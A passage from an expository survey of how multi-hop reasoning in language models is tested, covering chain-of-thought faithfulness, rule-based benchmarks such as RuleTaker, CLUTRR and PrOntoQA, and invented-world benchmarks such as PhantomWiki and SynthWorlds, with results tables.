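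If no derivation was saved, one can compare several attempts by the same model. Ling and colleagues' method, CRAFT, collects five explanations, discards steps that differ from the rest and builds a new explanation from what they share. It improved accuracy in logic and mathematics, but it would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time, such as always giving 1960 as the year Karbyshev was born.

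Other checks use the documents a model has read. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) examines models that search for information to answer multi-hop questions. It compares each claim with what the question requires and with the evidence retrieved up to that point. Most errors were invented claims about documents. Some models also failed to break the question into its hops, and this sometimes happened even when the final answer was right, though less often.

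A right answer with wrong steps is less surprising when the question can be answered without the steps. Under the quality rules for *Omanic* (2026), a set of multi-hop questions with an answer for each hop, reviewers must therefore try to reach the answer without the intermediate hops. The question about the two soldiers would fail this test, because the dates of their lives make it a good guess that they served in the same war.

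### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. An explanation can match the derivation perfectly without being faithful. Unfaithful reasoning is hard to spot with generated questions because a correct derivation is easy to write. A model that has memorized that Kinkaku-ji is in Japan can add Kyoto to its explanation afterwards, and the text will be the same as if it had used Kyoto to find the answer. Evaluators who check the steps therefore still need to make sure that the training text omits the conclusion.

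*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* reviews several kinds of evidence that models' written explanations often don't reflect how they reach their answers. When experimenters add a hint to the prompt, explanations from models trained to reason in writing acknowledge its influence more often than those from other models, but far from always. A model's activations can also indicate whether its answer will be correct before the text reaches that answer, so experimenters can stop the model early with little loss of accuracy. On some tasks, replacing the written steps with meaningless strings preserves much of their benefit, which suggests that the steps help more by allowing extra computation than through their content.

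The same review also gives the case for written steps. In some systems, a separate program carries out the steps that the model writes, so the answer depends on them by design. Written reasoning also tends to be more informative when the task can't be done without intermediate results, as is often the case with two-hop questions. Balesni and colleagues' models scored at chance on questions about invented couples unless they wrote out the steps, so they can't have known the answers first and justified them afterwards. GPT-4o answered few SOCRATES questions without written steps and most with them, which supports the same argument for real facts.

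Extra computing time doesn't seem to explain these gains. In Greenblatt's tests, filler text helped the stronger models, but it brought none of them close to the nearly perfect score that Claude Opus 4.5 reached with written reasoning. Writing the bridge's name plausibly helps because the model can then read "Kyoto" as ordinary input and start the second lookup from its first layer. This avoids both problems found inside networks, where the bridge can appear too late or in a form that later layers can't use.

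None of this directly tests whether the answer depends on the content of the written steps. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* describes what such a test would require. The experimenter must change a step's content while keeping the amount of computation the same, and the answer must change to match. Equally long text without that content must not have the same effect. Most existing studies change the length and content of the reasoning together, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

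A generator suits this experiment because it can invent the facts. Suppose a model has learned that Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing, and that another invented person was born in a different city. The experimenter replaces Hay's name in the model's written reasoning with that person's and lets the model continue. If the answer changes to the other city, the written name determined it, but if the answer is still "Showing", it came from somewhere else. Real facts would make the result harder to interpret, because a model given the false statement that Kinkaku-ji is in Lagos may correct it.

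The argument from two-hop questions also gets weaker as models improve, because it relies on models failing without written steps, and recent models answer many such questions immediately. For those questions, a correct explanation may have produced the answer, or it may have been written to fit an answer the model already had. An experimenter can at least identify these questions by asking each one several times without written steps, then treat the explanation as evidence of explicit reasoning only for the questions the model fails.

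## Benchmarks that put the facts and rules in the prompt

Most of the tests so far require a model to recall facts and then draw a conclusion from them, so a wrong answer can come from either step. Other benchmarks remove the need for recall by stating every premise in the prompt. 2WikiMultiHopQA includes the premises in its paragraphs, but its facts are real, so a model may still remember the answer. If a program makes up new facts for each question, a model can get the right answer only by using the prompt or guessing.

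### RuleTaker

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a generator that several later benchmarks use or extend. RuleTaker gives each question its own theory of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in simple English. For example, one theory contains the fact "Bob is big" and the rules "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green", and the question is whether Bob is green. Answering it takes two applications of a rule, so the question has a depth of 2. A question has a depth of 0 if its answer appears directly in the theory.

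The generator picks names, attributes and rules at random, computes the deductive closure by forward chaining, and discards the theory if no conclusion is deep enough. At each depth, it uses a derived fact as a question whose answer is "true" and a negated one as a question whose answer is "false". It also makes questions from statements that don't follow from the theory. These count as false because the benchmark stipulates the closed-world assumption. Every question therefore has an answer, but some answers are strange. Given only the rule "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", a model should conclude that the car isn't working, because nothing in the theory proves that it has gas.

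Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and fine-tuned a copy of RoBERTa on each. Every copy scored at least 99% on new theories from its own dataset. The table shows how four of the copies scored on questions up to depth 5.

| Deepest training question | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
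| 0 | 100% | 58% | 34% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 100% | 99% | 37% | 23% | 11% | 12% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 71% | 43% | 37% |
| 3 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

Training up to depth 3 was enough for almost perfect answers at depths 4 and 5, but training up to depth 2 wasn't. The scores near 10% are far below chance because the copy trained at depth 0 had learned to call every statement false unless the theory stated it, and the correct answer to most of the deepest questions is "true".

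A transformer can therefore learn to imitate a deduction program, and Clark and colleagues leave open whether that is reasoning. Their results don't show that models acquire this ability from ordinary text, because each copy of the model was trained on about 70,000 questions of the same kind. Each rule can also have only one variable, standing for an unspecified person or thing, which excludes transitivity and composition. The researchers left out rules with several variables because such rules are hard to put into fluent English.

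### Proofs as well as answers

Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to give a proof as well as an answer. They used T5 with 11 billion parameters and added a version of the data that makes the open-world assumption and so has a third answer, "unknown". They compared two methods. In the first, the model writes the whole proof and the answer at once. In the second, a form of forward chaining, the model draws a single conclusion, a program adds it to the theory, and the cycle repeats until nothing new follows.

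Both methods worked well at depths that the training data covered. The table shows results at depth 5 after training up to depth 3. A proof counts as right only if it matches a correct proof exactly.

| Method | Answers, closed world | Proofs, closed world | Answers, open world | Proofs, open world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 73% | 27% | 94% | 35% |
| One step at a time | 99% | 88% | 99% | 86% |

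In the open-world version, the all-at-once model failed to give a correct proof for most of its right answers. When Tafjord and colleagues asked the model separately about each step of its correct proofs, it confirmed every step in fewer than half of those proofs. The step-by-step method avoids this problem because the program builds each proof from conclusions that the model drew. However, the method has to derive everything that follows from the theory before it looks for the answer.

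### Family stories that leave out the rules

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) gives the model the facts but not the rules. Each question comes with a short story about a family and asks how two people are related. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd. Boyd then takes his own son, Jim, to a baseball game. The story never states that Brett is Jim's grandfather, so the model must infer it using rules about kinship.

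The generator works backwards from a relation in a random family tree, repeatedly replacing a fact with two others that imply it until the chain reaches the required length. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of chains of up to three facts, and the generator joins these to make longer stories.

The training data includes every rule for joining two facts but omits a tenth of the longer combinations and a fifth of the paraphrases. Every model became less accurate as the stories grew longer. On stories with two or three facts, the best model that read the text scored 67%, while a network that received the family tree as a graph scored 100%. The gap nearly closed when the test stories reused paraphrases from training, so unfamiliar wording had caused most of it, not unfamiliar combinations of rules. Crowd workers under time pressure also struggled, getting only 40% to 50% of the longer stories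 right, though trained annotators with unlimited time solved them all.

Gontier, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, trained small transformers on stories with two, four and six facts and tested them on stories with two to ten. The training data contained every fact in the tests but, for most tests, only about half of the inference steps. When the stories used simple template sentences, most models handled new inference steps, including in stories with three and five facts, but accuracy fell steeply beyond six facts. When the stories were worded by crowd workers, the models failed even at lengths seen in training.

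On the template stories, the models that answered directly tended to do better than those that wrote a proof first. Later models gained a lot from written reasoning, but these networks had only a few million parameters, and most of their proofs for longer stories were invalid, which probably led to wrong answers. Some models also gave right answers after invalid proofs, much as T5 did.

These scores are now out of date. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that frontier reasoning models outperform the other systems it found that use no handwritten kinship rules. It also describes a method that learns such rules from a model's written reasoning and repairs the steps that break them. With GPT-5.4, this method solved 75% of stories with eight to ten relations, though on its own sample of stories. The paper's own system, when given the family graphs, missed only nine short stories, and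 in all nine the benchmark's rules lead to two different answers. Kinship rules easily produce such conflicts because, for example, a grandmother's daughter can be a mother or an aunt.

### Invented categories

Leaving out the rules tests whether a model can supply them, but models can learn kinship rules from ordinary text. To test deduction alone, a benchmark has to state rules that a model couldn't have learned in advance. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, which replaces real categories with made-up words. In one question, Alex is a zumpus, zumpuses are tumpuses, tumpuses are wumpuses, wumpuses are impuses, every impus is a dumpus, and no dumpus is hot. Concluding that Alex isn't hot takes five steps, and knowledge of real animals can't help or mislead the model.

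InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, correctly reached "Alex is a dumpus". The prompt also states that dumpuses are vumpuses, and the model followed this branch to a dead end. It then invented a rule that numpuses are jompuses, which led it back to zumpuses, and finished with "Alex is feisty. True". Every step before the invented rule was valid, but the model had taken a branch that did not lead to the answer. A prompt with a single chain and no side branches would have hidden this weakness, because only one step would have been available at each point.

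### One premise in the prompt and one in memory

*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model can combine a statement in the prompt with a fact it has stored. For example, the prompt includes the statement that mammals have belly buttons, and the question is whether a whale has one. To deduce the answer, the model has to recall that a whale is a mammal. Balesni and colleagues later similarly combined a new fact with an old one, but they taught the new fact through fine-tuning.

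Talmor and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 31,000 such examples, half of which left out the fact about the category. They tested it on different animals and properties, and also on the transitivity of "has part", for which it had no training examples. For instance, hands contain cells and cells contain atoms, so hands contain atoms.

| Relevant premises in the prompt | Categories | Parts |
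|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 71% |
| One | 89% | 87% |
| Both | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Most errors with one premise came from missing knowledge. The researchers asked the model separately about the categories each question depended on. When it had all of them right, it answered 99.7% of the main questions correctly, compared with 13% when it had all of them wrong. The model was wrong about 17% of the categories, and correcting these mistakes in the prompt raised its overall score from 89% to 98%.

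The model scored 65% without either premise, which shows that it already knew some of the answers. To remove this advantage, Talmor and colleagues made up properties such as "is a group-1". Accuracy was then 77% overall and 95% when the model's stored facts were all correct.

Association may still explain part of this success. The prompt typically contains a competing statement, such as that fish don't have belly buttons, so a model can do well by choosing whichever category is more closely associated with "whale". A simpler network that started only with word vectors that ignore context scored 61% with neither premise, 76% with one and only 80% with both. It was therefore poor at deduction and must have gained much of its advantage from the similarity between words.

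### Long chains in everyday scenarios

*SCoRE* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 100,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, with chains of 2 to 11 hops. Its generator places people, objects or events in one of 11 scenarios, such as seats in a restaurant or a weekly timetable. It derives everything true of the arrangement, then adds randomly chosen facts to the question until only one arrangement fits them.

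Some premises in SCoRE are everyday knowledge that the prompt doesn't state. In one example, four zoo enclosures hold a carp, a duck, a turkey and a fox. The animal in the third has four fewer legs than the one in the fourth, and the animal in the second can swim, so the turkey must be in the first. Answering requires knowing how many legs each animal has, so SCoRE doesn't test deduction alone, although the missing facts are mostly easy.

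Of the 13 models tested, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with 70%, while undergraduates averaged 82%. On the hardest questions, the models averaged 48%. The undergraduates were clearly better than the models at questions about space, but o1-mini did better than the average undergraduate at questions about time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

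Several kinds of error had little to do with long chains of reasoning. When a question had more than one right option, models sometimes stopped after finding the first. Models also read too much into some questions. For example, o1-preview argued that a birdcage could be "the item with white flowers" because somebody might decorate it with them. A program that grades only the chosen options would count both kinds of error as failures of reasoning.

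### Two hops in seven sentences

The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* is about as simple as a two-hop question can be. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more introduce new people, each born in the same year as someone in the first group. The names and years are random. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence about one of the new people, "[Name] was born in the year of", which the model has to complete without writing out intermediate steps.

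The study trained transformers and three other kinds of network from scratch, at sizes from 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of text. Only the largest transformers clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50%. A model that solves a share p of the questions and guesses the rest scores p + (1 − p)/3, so a score of 50% corresponds to solving only a quarter of them. Adding three worked examples to the prompt made no noticeable difference, nor did asking about cities or colleges instead of years.

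RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, handled five rule applications in RuleTaker because it had trained on tens of thousands of similar questions, while these models had trained on none made for the purpose. The study therefore recommends adding multi-hop examples to the training text early on. Greater scale also appears to help, since Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes on Greenblatt's two-hop and three-hop questions when the prompt supplied the facts. But Opus also had further training after pretraining and was given each problem more than once, so size may not be the only reason.

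### Premises, depth and wording

The main advantage of these benchmarks over questions about unstated facts is that experimenters know the model has every premise, so they don't need to test each fact separately or leave out questions whose facts the model lacks. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which invent whole worlds, also let experimenters control the premises. However, real words can still bring in outside knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues' renaming test suggests. A high score also doesn't show whether a model can combine facts it has stored, which most ordinary questions require.

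A generator that writes its own premises can make chains of any depth. When a chain relies on facts stored in the model, each extra hop makes it more likely that one is missing. If a model has stored 90% of the facts, and gaps are independent, it has every fact it needs for only 35% of ten-hop chains. But deeper questions tend to come with longer prompts, as in CLUTRR, where every extra hop adds a fact to the story. Length alone can lower accuracy, as the unrelated text in the birth-year test did, so a fair comparison needs shallow questions with equally long prompts.

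The main disadvantage of these benchmarks is that their questions are unnatural. A tourist might ask which country a temple is in, but a question like whether Bob is green has no use outside the test. More natural wording makes the test harder for models to read and the answer key less certain. Clark and colleagues had crowd workers rewrite RuleTaker's theories, and the best of the original models scored 67% on the new versions, though training on similar rewrites raised accuracy to 99%. Some rewrites also changed the logic. One gives Charlie "green teeth" where the original theory made him green, and the answer key still treats him as green.

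### Template artefacts

A template artefact is a pattern that comes from the way a program writes its questions, not from the logic they are meant to test. A model can learn the pattern instead of the logic. Talmor and colleagues found an example in a second task, where the prompt gives the number of members in a band and names some or all of them. The model must decide whether another person belongs, and the answer is "no" if the prompt already names every member. When the prompt contained no irrelevant statements, the model learned to count sentences and ignored their content.

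Irrelevant statements can also give clues to the answer. In CLUTRR, most of the text-reading models did better when the researchers added facts that the question didn't require, and one model's score rose from 58% to 76%. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the added sentences revealed whether a character was male or female, which rules out about half of the possible relations.

Deleting a necessary premise can expose such shortcuts. Clark and colleagues removed sentences that a true conclusion depended on, so the right answer became "false". RoBERTa had answered more than 99% of the original questions correctly, but it changed its answer in 81% of the altered cases and still called the statement true in the rest.

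Artefacts can also make a model fail on questions that a different generator would have prepared it for. Clark and colleagues wrote a theory about an electrical circuit by hand and tested the trained models on it. The copy of RoBERTa trained up to depth 1 scored 98%, but the one trained up to depth 5 scored 77%. Nearly all the errors that the copies with deeper training made were on one kind of false statement that the generator had rarely produced. ProofWriter's step-by-step method scored 97% on the same theory, perhaps because single steps vary less between theories than whole proofs do.

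An ordinary test set wouldn't have revealed this blind spot, because the same generator produces both the training and the test questions. Tests of unstated facts are less exposed to this problem when the models haven't been trained on the benchmark, though shortcuts learned from the original training text are a problem for them instead. Current models can also answer RuleTaker or CLUTRR questions without special training, so they can't learn patterns in the generator's questions unless a developer has trained them on the published data.

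## Benchmarks built on invented worlds

Benchmarks become less useful once their questions are public. MuSiQue, released in 2021, is a set of multi-hop questions meant to be unanswerable without the accompanying text. But Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama 3.3 70B gets an F1 score above 26% on them without any text.

If a program invents the people, places and documents, no earlier text can contain the answers, and nobody has to search for names that occur together. Because the model reads the documents during the test, this approach also avoids the problems with invented facts learned by fine-tuning. PrOntoQA uses made-up categories in a short prompt, while newer benchmarks invent worlds with up to a million documents.

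Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025) explain in *PhantomWiki* that changing a few real facts is difficult because other articles may contradict the changes. If an experimenter changes Mozart's year of birth to 2025, for example, Beethoven's article may also need to change, because it may mention that the two met in 1787. Inventing a world from scratch avoids this problem.

### How PhantomWiki builds a world

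PhantomWiki first builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child until the world has the required number of people. It then makes each pair of people friends with a fixed probability. It also gives each person a date of birth that fits their family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.

Each person gets an article of about 160 tokens, made of template-generated sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The articles mention only friends and immediate family, such as siblings and sons. A question about a nephew therefore takes two steps, and one about a second cousin takes five.

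A grammar produces the questions by putting one description inside another. "Who is the friend of David?" can grow into "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching?" For each question, the program also writes a Prolog query that finds the answers:

```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).

?- hobby(P, "birdwatching"), friend(P, Q), nephew(Q, Y).
```

The rule means that Y is X's nephew if X has a sibling A whose son is Y. The query returns every right answer, because the program has all the facts. The model receives only the articles and must supply the definition of "nephew" itself.

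### A new world for each test

Gong and colleagues published a generator rather than a fixed set of questions, so each evaluation can use a new world. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, and each pair may or may not be friends, so friendships alone allow 2¹²²⁵ different worlds. Generating a world of 1,000 people, with its articles and questions, takes about three seconds on an ordinary processor, and a world of a million people takes just under four hours.

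Publishing the questions from one world therefore doesn't reveal the answers in the next. There is a strong argument that this protects against memorising the facts, though Gong and colleagues left it to future work to test how well it works. But the wording and the types of question stay the same, and a developer can run the generator to give a model practice.

### More steps and more people

Gong and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025, using 500 questions per world and usually three worlds of each size. Many questions have several answers, so they scored each response with F1, which falls if the model omits a correct name or adds a wrong one. The table shows GPT-4o's scores.

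| What GPT-4o received | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the articles | 27% | 17% | Too long |
| All the articles, with worked examples of written reasoning | 51% | 41% | Too long |
| The four articles most similar to the question | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| A search tool, used step by step | 39% | 37% | 37% |

In the smallest world, models that had all the articles or a search tool answered the easiest questions almost perfectly. Their scores fell steadily as the number of steps increased, approaching zero at about 15 steps when the prompt contained all the articles.

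Models that received only four articles scored near zero on questions with five or more steps, because a single search can't find all the articles they need. To answer "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?", a model must read David's article to learn the friend's name before it can look up the friend.

Longer questions can also have more answers. One worked example in the prompt asks for the friends of Alvaro Smock's children. He has two children, who have ten different friends between them, so even this two-step question has ten right answers. A model that understands every relation can still lose marks by forgetting one branch, so PhantomWiki tests whether a model can keep track of every branch as well as chain relations.

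### The same world under two sets of names

A low score in an invented world is hard to interpret because the questions may be too difficult, or the model may lack background knowledge it normally relies on. To separate these explanations, Gu and colleagues built two sets of documents that describe the same network of facts, one with real names and one with invented names.

One benchmark starts with 161,000 facts from Wikidata and uses a language model to rename the people, places and organisations. Geoffrey Hinton might become Caleb Ardent. If Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A city keeps a city-like name, but the new name shouldn't hint at the old one, as "Torioka" would for Tokyo. Every date moves by 39 years.

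Another language model wrote the documents using the invented names. It had no facts about Caleb Ardent to recall, so it could add little from memory. The researchers then made a copy of each document with the real names restored, which produced more than 6,000 pairs of nearly identical documents. Finally, they told a model that each invented page described something real in disguise, and deleted every page whose subject the model correctly guessed.

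The first task consists of 1,200 multi-hop questions, each built from two to four single facts on different pages. In the second, a model has to get from one page to another by following links, in at most 30 moves. The knowledge advantage gap is the difference between a model's scores in the two worlds:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

The table gives F1 for the questions and the success rate for navigation, both in percent.

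| Task | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini 2.0 Flash, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Questions, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Questions, search and reasoning in turn | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Questions, ten documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |
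| Navigation, links only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| Navigation, links and page text | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 41.5 | 28.0 | 13.5 |

The questions have the same structure and need the same number of steps in both worlds, so the difference in scores between them estimates how much stored knowledge contributes. Without documents, models score near zero on the invented world, which confirms that they can't answer its questions from stored knowledge.

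The ten documents in the prompt always included the ones needed to answer the question. Both models did slightly better with invented names than with real ones, and the two other models tested this way, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, did about ten points better. Stored knowledge therefore didn't help the models combine facts given in the prompt. Gu and colleagues suggest that it interfered, because a model may rely on stored knowledge about a real person instead of the document.

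Stored knowledge helped mainly with finding the right documents. A single search found 56% of the documents GPT-5-mini needed when the names were real and 45% when they were invented. In navigation, a model that knows Ghent is in Belgium can guess that Ghent's page leads towards Brussels. When GPT-5-mini moved through the real world seeing only links, its written reasoning mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its moves. This fell to 35% when it could also read the text.

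### What else renaming changes

When supplied with ten documents, the models read the invented versions at least as well as the real ones. This is evidence that the invented names and sometimes odd dates, such as a presidency that begins in 2048 instead of 2009, did not make the documents harder to read. If they had, the gap would overestimate the role of stored knowledge.

The search software is a bigger complication because it uses language models to index the documents and match them to a question, and these models may also work better with familiar names. Part of the gap in the search conditions may therefore reflect the search software's knowledge rather than the answering model's.

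The gap also combines the helpful and harmful effects of stored knowledge. If stored knowledge makes ten answers right and ten others wrong, the gap is zero even though it changed 20 answers. A gap near zero therefore doesn't prove that stored knowledge had no effect.

Gu and colleagues changed only names that start with a capital letter, so some real-world knowledge still applies after the renaming. They removed pages with clues to the original names, such as the word "einsteinium", which would reveal who a renamed scientist was. They deliberately kept general knowledge, such as what a university is, because the questions are meant to require it.

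### Training on invented worlds

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that practise on invented worlds get better at real questions, which would mean that the two kinds of question require some of the same skills. They trained four small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 questions from each of four generators. One generator was PhantomWiki, with 31 worlds of 25 people each. The others produced arithmetic word problems, questions about family relations, and puzzles about who is lying.

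They used reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward r, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on

advantage = (r − mean reward for the question) / standard deviation of those rewards

The program checks only the final answer, so the model has to find useful intermediate steps by itself.

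For the test, they put documents in the prompt and asked 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue, the real-world half of SynthWorlds, and CofCA, which rewrites Wikipedia-based questions to remove facts that models may have memorised. After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved its F1 by 56% to 131% relative to its original scores, which were low (36% on HotpotQA and 14% on MuSiQue).

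A model can also gain points by learning to mark its final answer in the required way. To measure this, Kabra and colleagues trained copies of the models with a reward for the format alone. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 2% to 43% on HotpotQA without any reward for being right. For the others, Kabra and colleagues conclude that format played no part, but their results for Qwen3-1.7B are less clear:

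| F1 on HotpotQA | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36% | 59% |
| Rewarded for format only | 38% | 64% |
| Trained to imitate arithmetic solutions | 40% | 58% |
| Rewarded for right answers in arithmetic | 48% | 67% |

Format may account for more than half of the larger model's gain from arithmetic training, but little of the smaller model's. The scores before training and with the format reward have a standard error of about two points.

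Kabra and colleagues attribute the transfer to "knowledge composition", the skill of combining information over several steps. As evidence, they found that the models' written reasoning on MuSiQue and CofCA contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on. The models also improved on PhantomWiki questions that involved new people and more steps than any in training.

But training on arithmetic problems and puzzles about liars also improved scores on the real benchmarks. The models may have learned something more general than composition, such as working carefully and not stopping too early. Either would be useful, but the higher scores would show that PhantomWiki and the real benchmarks test the same thing only if the models had learned composition.

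Training on real questions worked better than training on invented ones. Models with 4 and 7 billion parameters improved less consistently than smaller ones, but size may not be the reason, since Kabra and colleagues had to use less suitable settings for the larger models because memory was limited.

### Learning to search

In these experiments, the prompt contained the right documents. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) instead used PhantomWiki to train models that search for documents themselves. The training world has 1,000 people. The model receives only a question, then writes a query and reads the three articles that the search returns, repeating this for up to ten turns. The researchers trained four models on about 55,000 questions with up to seven hops, again rewarding only the final answer.

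The table gives F1 before and after training, in percent. FRAMES is a set of difficult questions that need 2 to 15 hops through Wikipedia.

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | SynthWorlds, real | SynthWorlds, invented | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 → 61 | 30 → 56 | 22 → 39 | 18 → 35 | 10 → 34 | 13 → 27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44 → 64 | 29 → 67 | 25 → 45 | 24 → 39 | 16 → 41 | 16 → 35 |
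| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 → 56 | 12 → 38 | 9 → 36 | 9 → 31 | 4 → 27 | 7 → 23 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36 → 48 | 22 → 42 | 18 → 27 | 17 → 27 | 10 → 18 | 14 → 22 |

Every score rose, and the training contained no real-world facts that could explain the gains. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to use the search tool and the answer format, especially for Llama, which started very low. The two Qwen models also learned to search more often when a question had more hops, which suggests they were following the chain of reasoning steps.

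The same paper compares this with training on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia. Real questions were better preparation for the three older benchmarks, which use the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. For the Qwen models, the invented world was better preparation for the newer benchmarks on average, but not for each of them. These results come from one training run per model:

| Model and training | SynthWorlds, real | SynthWorlds, invented | FRAMES |
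|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, invented world | 36% | 35% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, real questions | 38% | 25% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, invented world | 40% | 42% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, real questions | 43% | 34% | 31% |

Training in the invented world closed the knowledge advantage gap for both models, mainly by raising scores on questions with invented names. Scores on questions with real names were slightly lower than after training on real questions. The models seem to have become better at searching for unfamiliar names, which is useful for any subject that their original training didn't cover. For Llama and Phi, training on real questions still gave better results, even on the newer benchmarks.

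Kabra and colleagues also tested the trained models in a new world of 1,000 people, where they did as well as in the training world. The models had therefore not succeeded by memorising facts about the people they trained on, which partly fills the gap that Gong and colleagues left. But the result also shows that generating a new world for each test doesn't make scores comparable, because a model that has practised in one PhantomWiki world has an advantage in all of them over a model that has never seen one. Evaluators would need either to know whether a developer used the generator for training or to change the types of question as well as the facts.

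### Are invented worlds too regular?

Gu and colleagues criticise simple templates, citing PhantomWiki's sentences about David as an example. Real documents vary in wording, mention facts in passing and link to one another unevenly. In PhantomWiki, every pair of people is equally likely to be friends, whereas in SynthWorlds, as on the real web, a few pages have many links and most have only a few.

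Gong and colleagues chose templates because they guarantee correct articles. When they had Llama 3.3 70B write the articles instead, it introduced factual errors. SynthWorlds shows that careful checking can largely solve this problem. Two researchers compared 798 facts with the documents and found no contradictions, although about 1% of the facts were missing. The dataset cost $372 in language model fees, while PhantomWiki needs no language model.

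The gains on real benchmarks are a better answer to this objection, because a model that had learned only the templates would not have improved on questions based on Wikipedia. But the gains don't show that PhantomWiki measures reasoning accurately, since training on its questions could build a useful skill even if they contain shortcuts that make them a poor test.

*PhantomEnvironments* describes two such regularities. One came from PhantomWiki's original sampler, which built each chain from one end, so people at the edges of the network, such as those with few friends, were the answer too often. This pattern would hold in every new world, so a model could learn it. The researchers changed the sampler to start at a random point in the chain.

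Adding conditions to the questions, such as a date of birth or an occupation, created the other shortcut. These details are so specific that a model could often get the right article at once by pasting the whole question into the search tool. The model learned to do this instead of breaking the question into parts, and kept doing so on real questions, where it works less well.

For example, a question in MuSiQue asks which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte". The model trained with extra conditions searched for the whole question, then for slight variations of it, and gave the wrong song. The model trained on plain chains first found that the performer was Julian Lennon, then searched for the song McCartney wrote for him, and answered "Hey Jude".

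### Retrieval or inference?

A model can also fail in an invented world because it doesn't find the relevant sentences, even if it could have combined them. Gong and colleagues say their generator can vary the difficulty of retrieval and of reasoning separately. A world of 50 people takes up about 16,000 tokens, which fits easily in a prompt, and they can change the number of reasoning steps without changing the amount of text. To test retrieval, they make the world larger.

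The separation isn't complete. Each extra step also requires finding another fact, so errors in finding facts accumulate along the chain.

A larger world can also change the questions. In a world of 5,000 people and about 600 hobbies, around eight people share each hobby. A question that starts from "the person whose hobby is birdwatching" then has about eight starting points, and the model must follow them all.

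Results from *π-CoT* (2025), which combines written reasoning with Prolog, roughly show how much each difficulty matters. Every prompt included the articles, and one world had ten times as much text as the other.

| F1 on PhantomWiki | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | 72% | 42% |
| π-CoT | 91% | 57% |

Better organised reasoning closed about two thirds of the gap to a perfect score in the smaller world, but only about a quarter in the larger one. Most of the errors in the smaller world therefore came from handling the steps. π-CoT scored 34 points lower in the larger world than in the smaller one, a bigger difference than its gain over ordinary reasoning in either world. Scores from small worlds are therefore better evidence about inference, because scores from large ones depend heavily on finding the facts.
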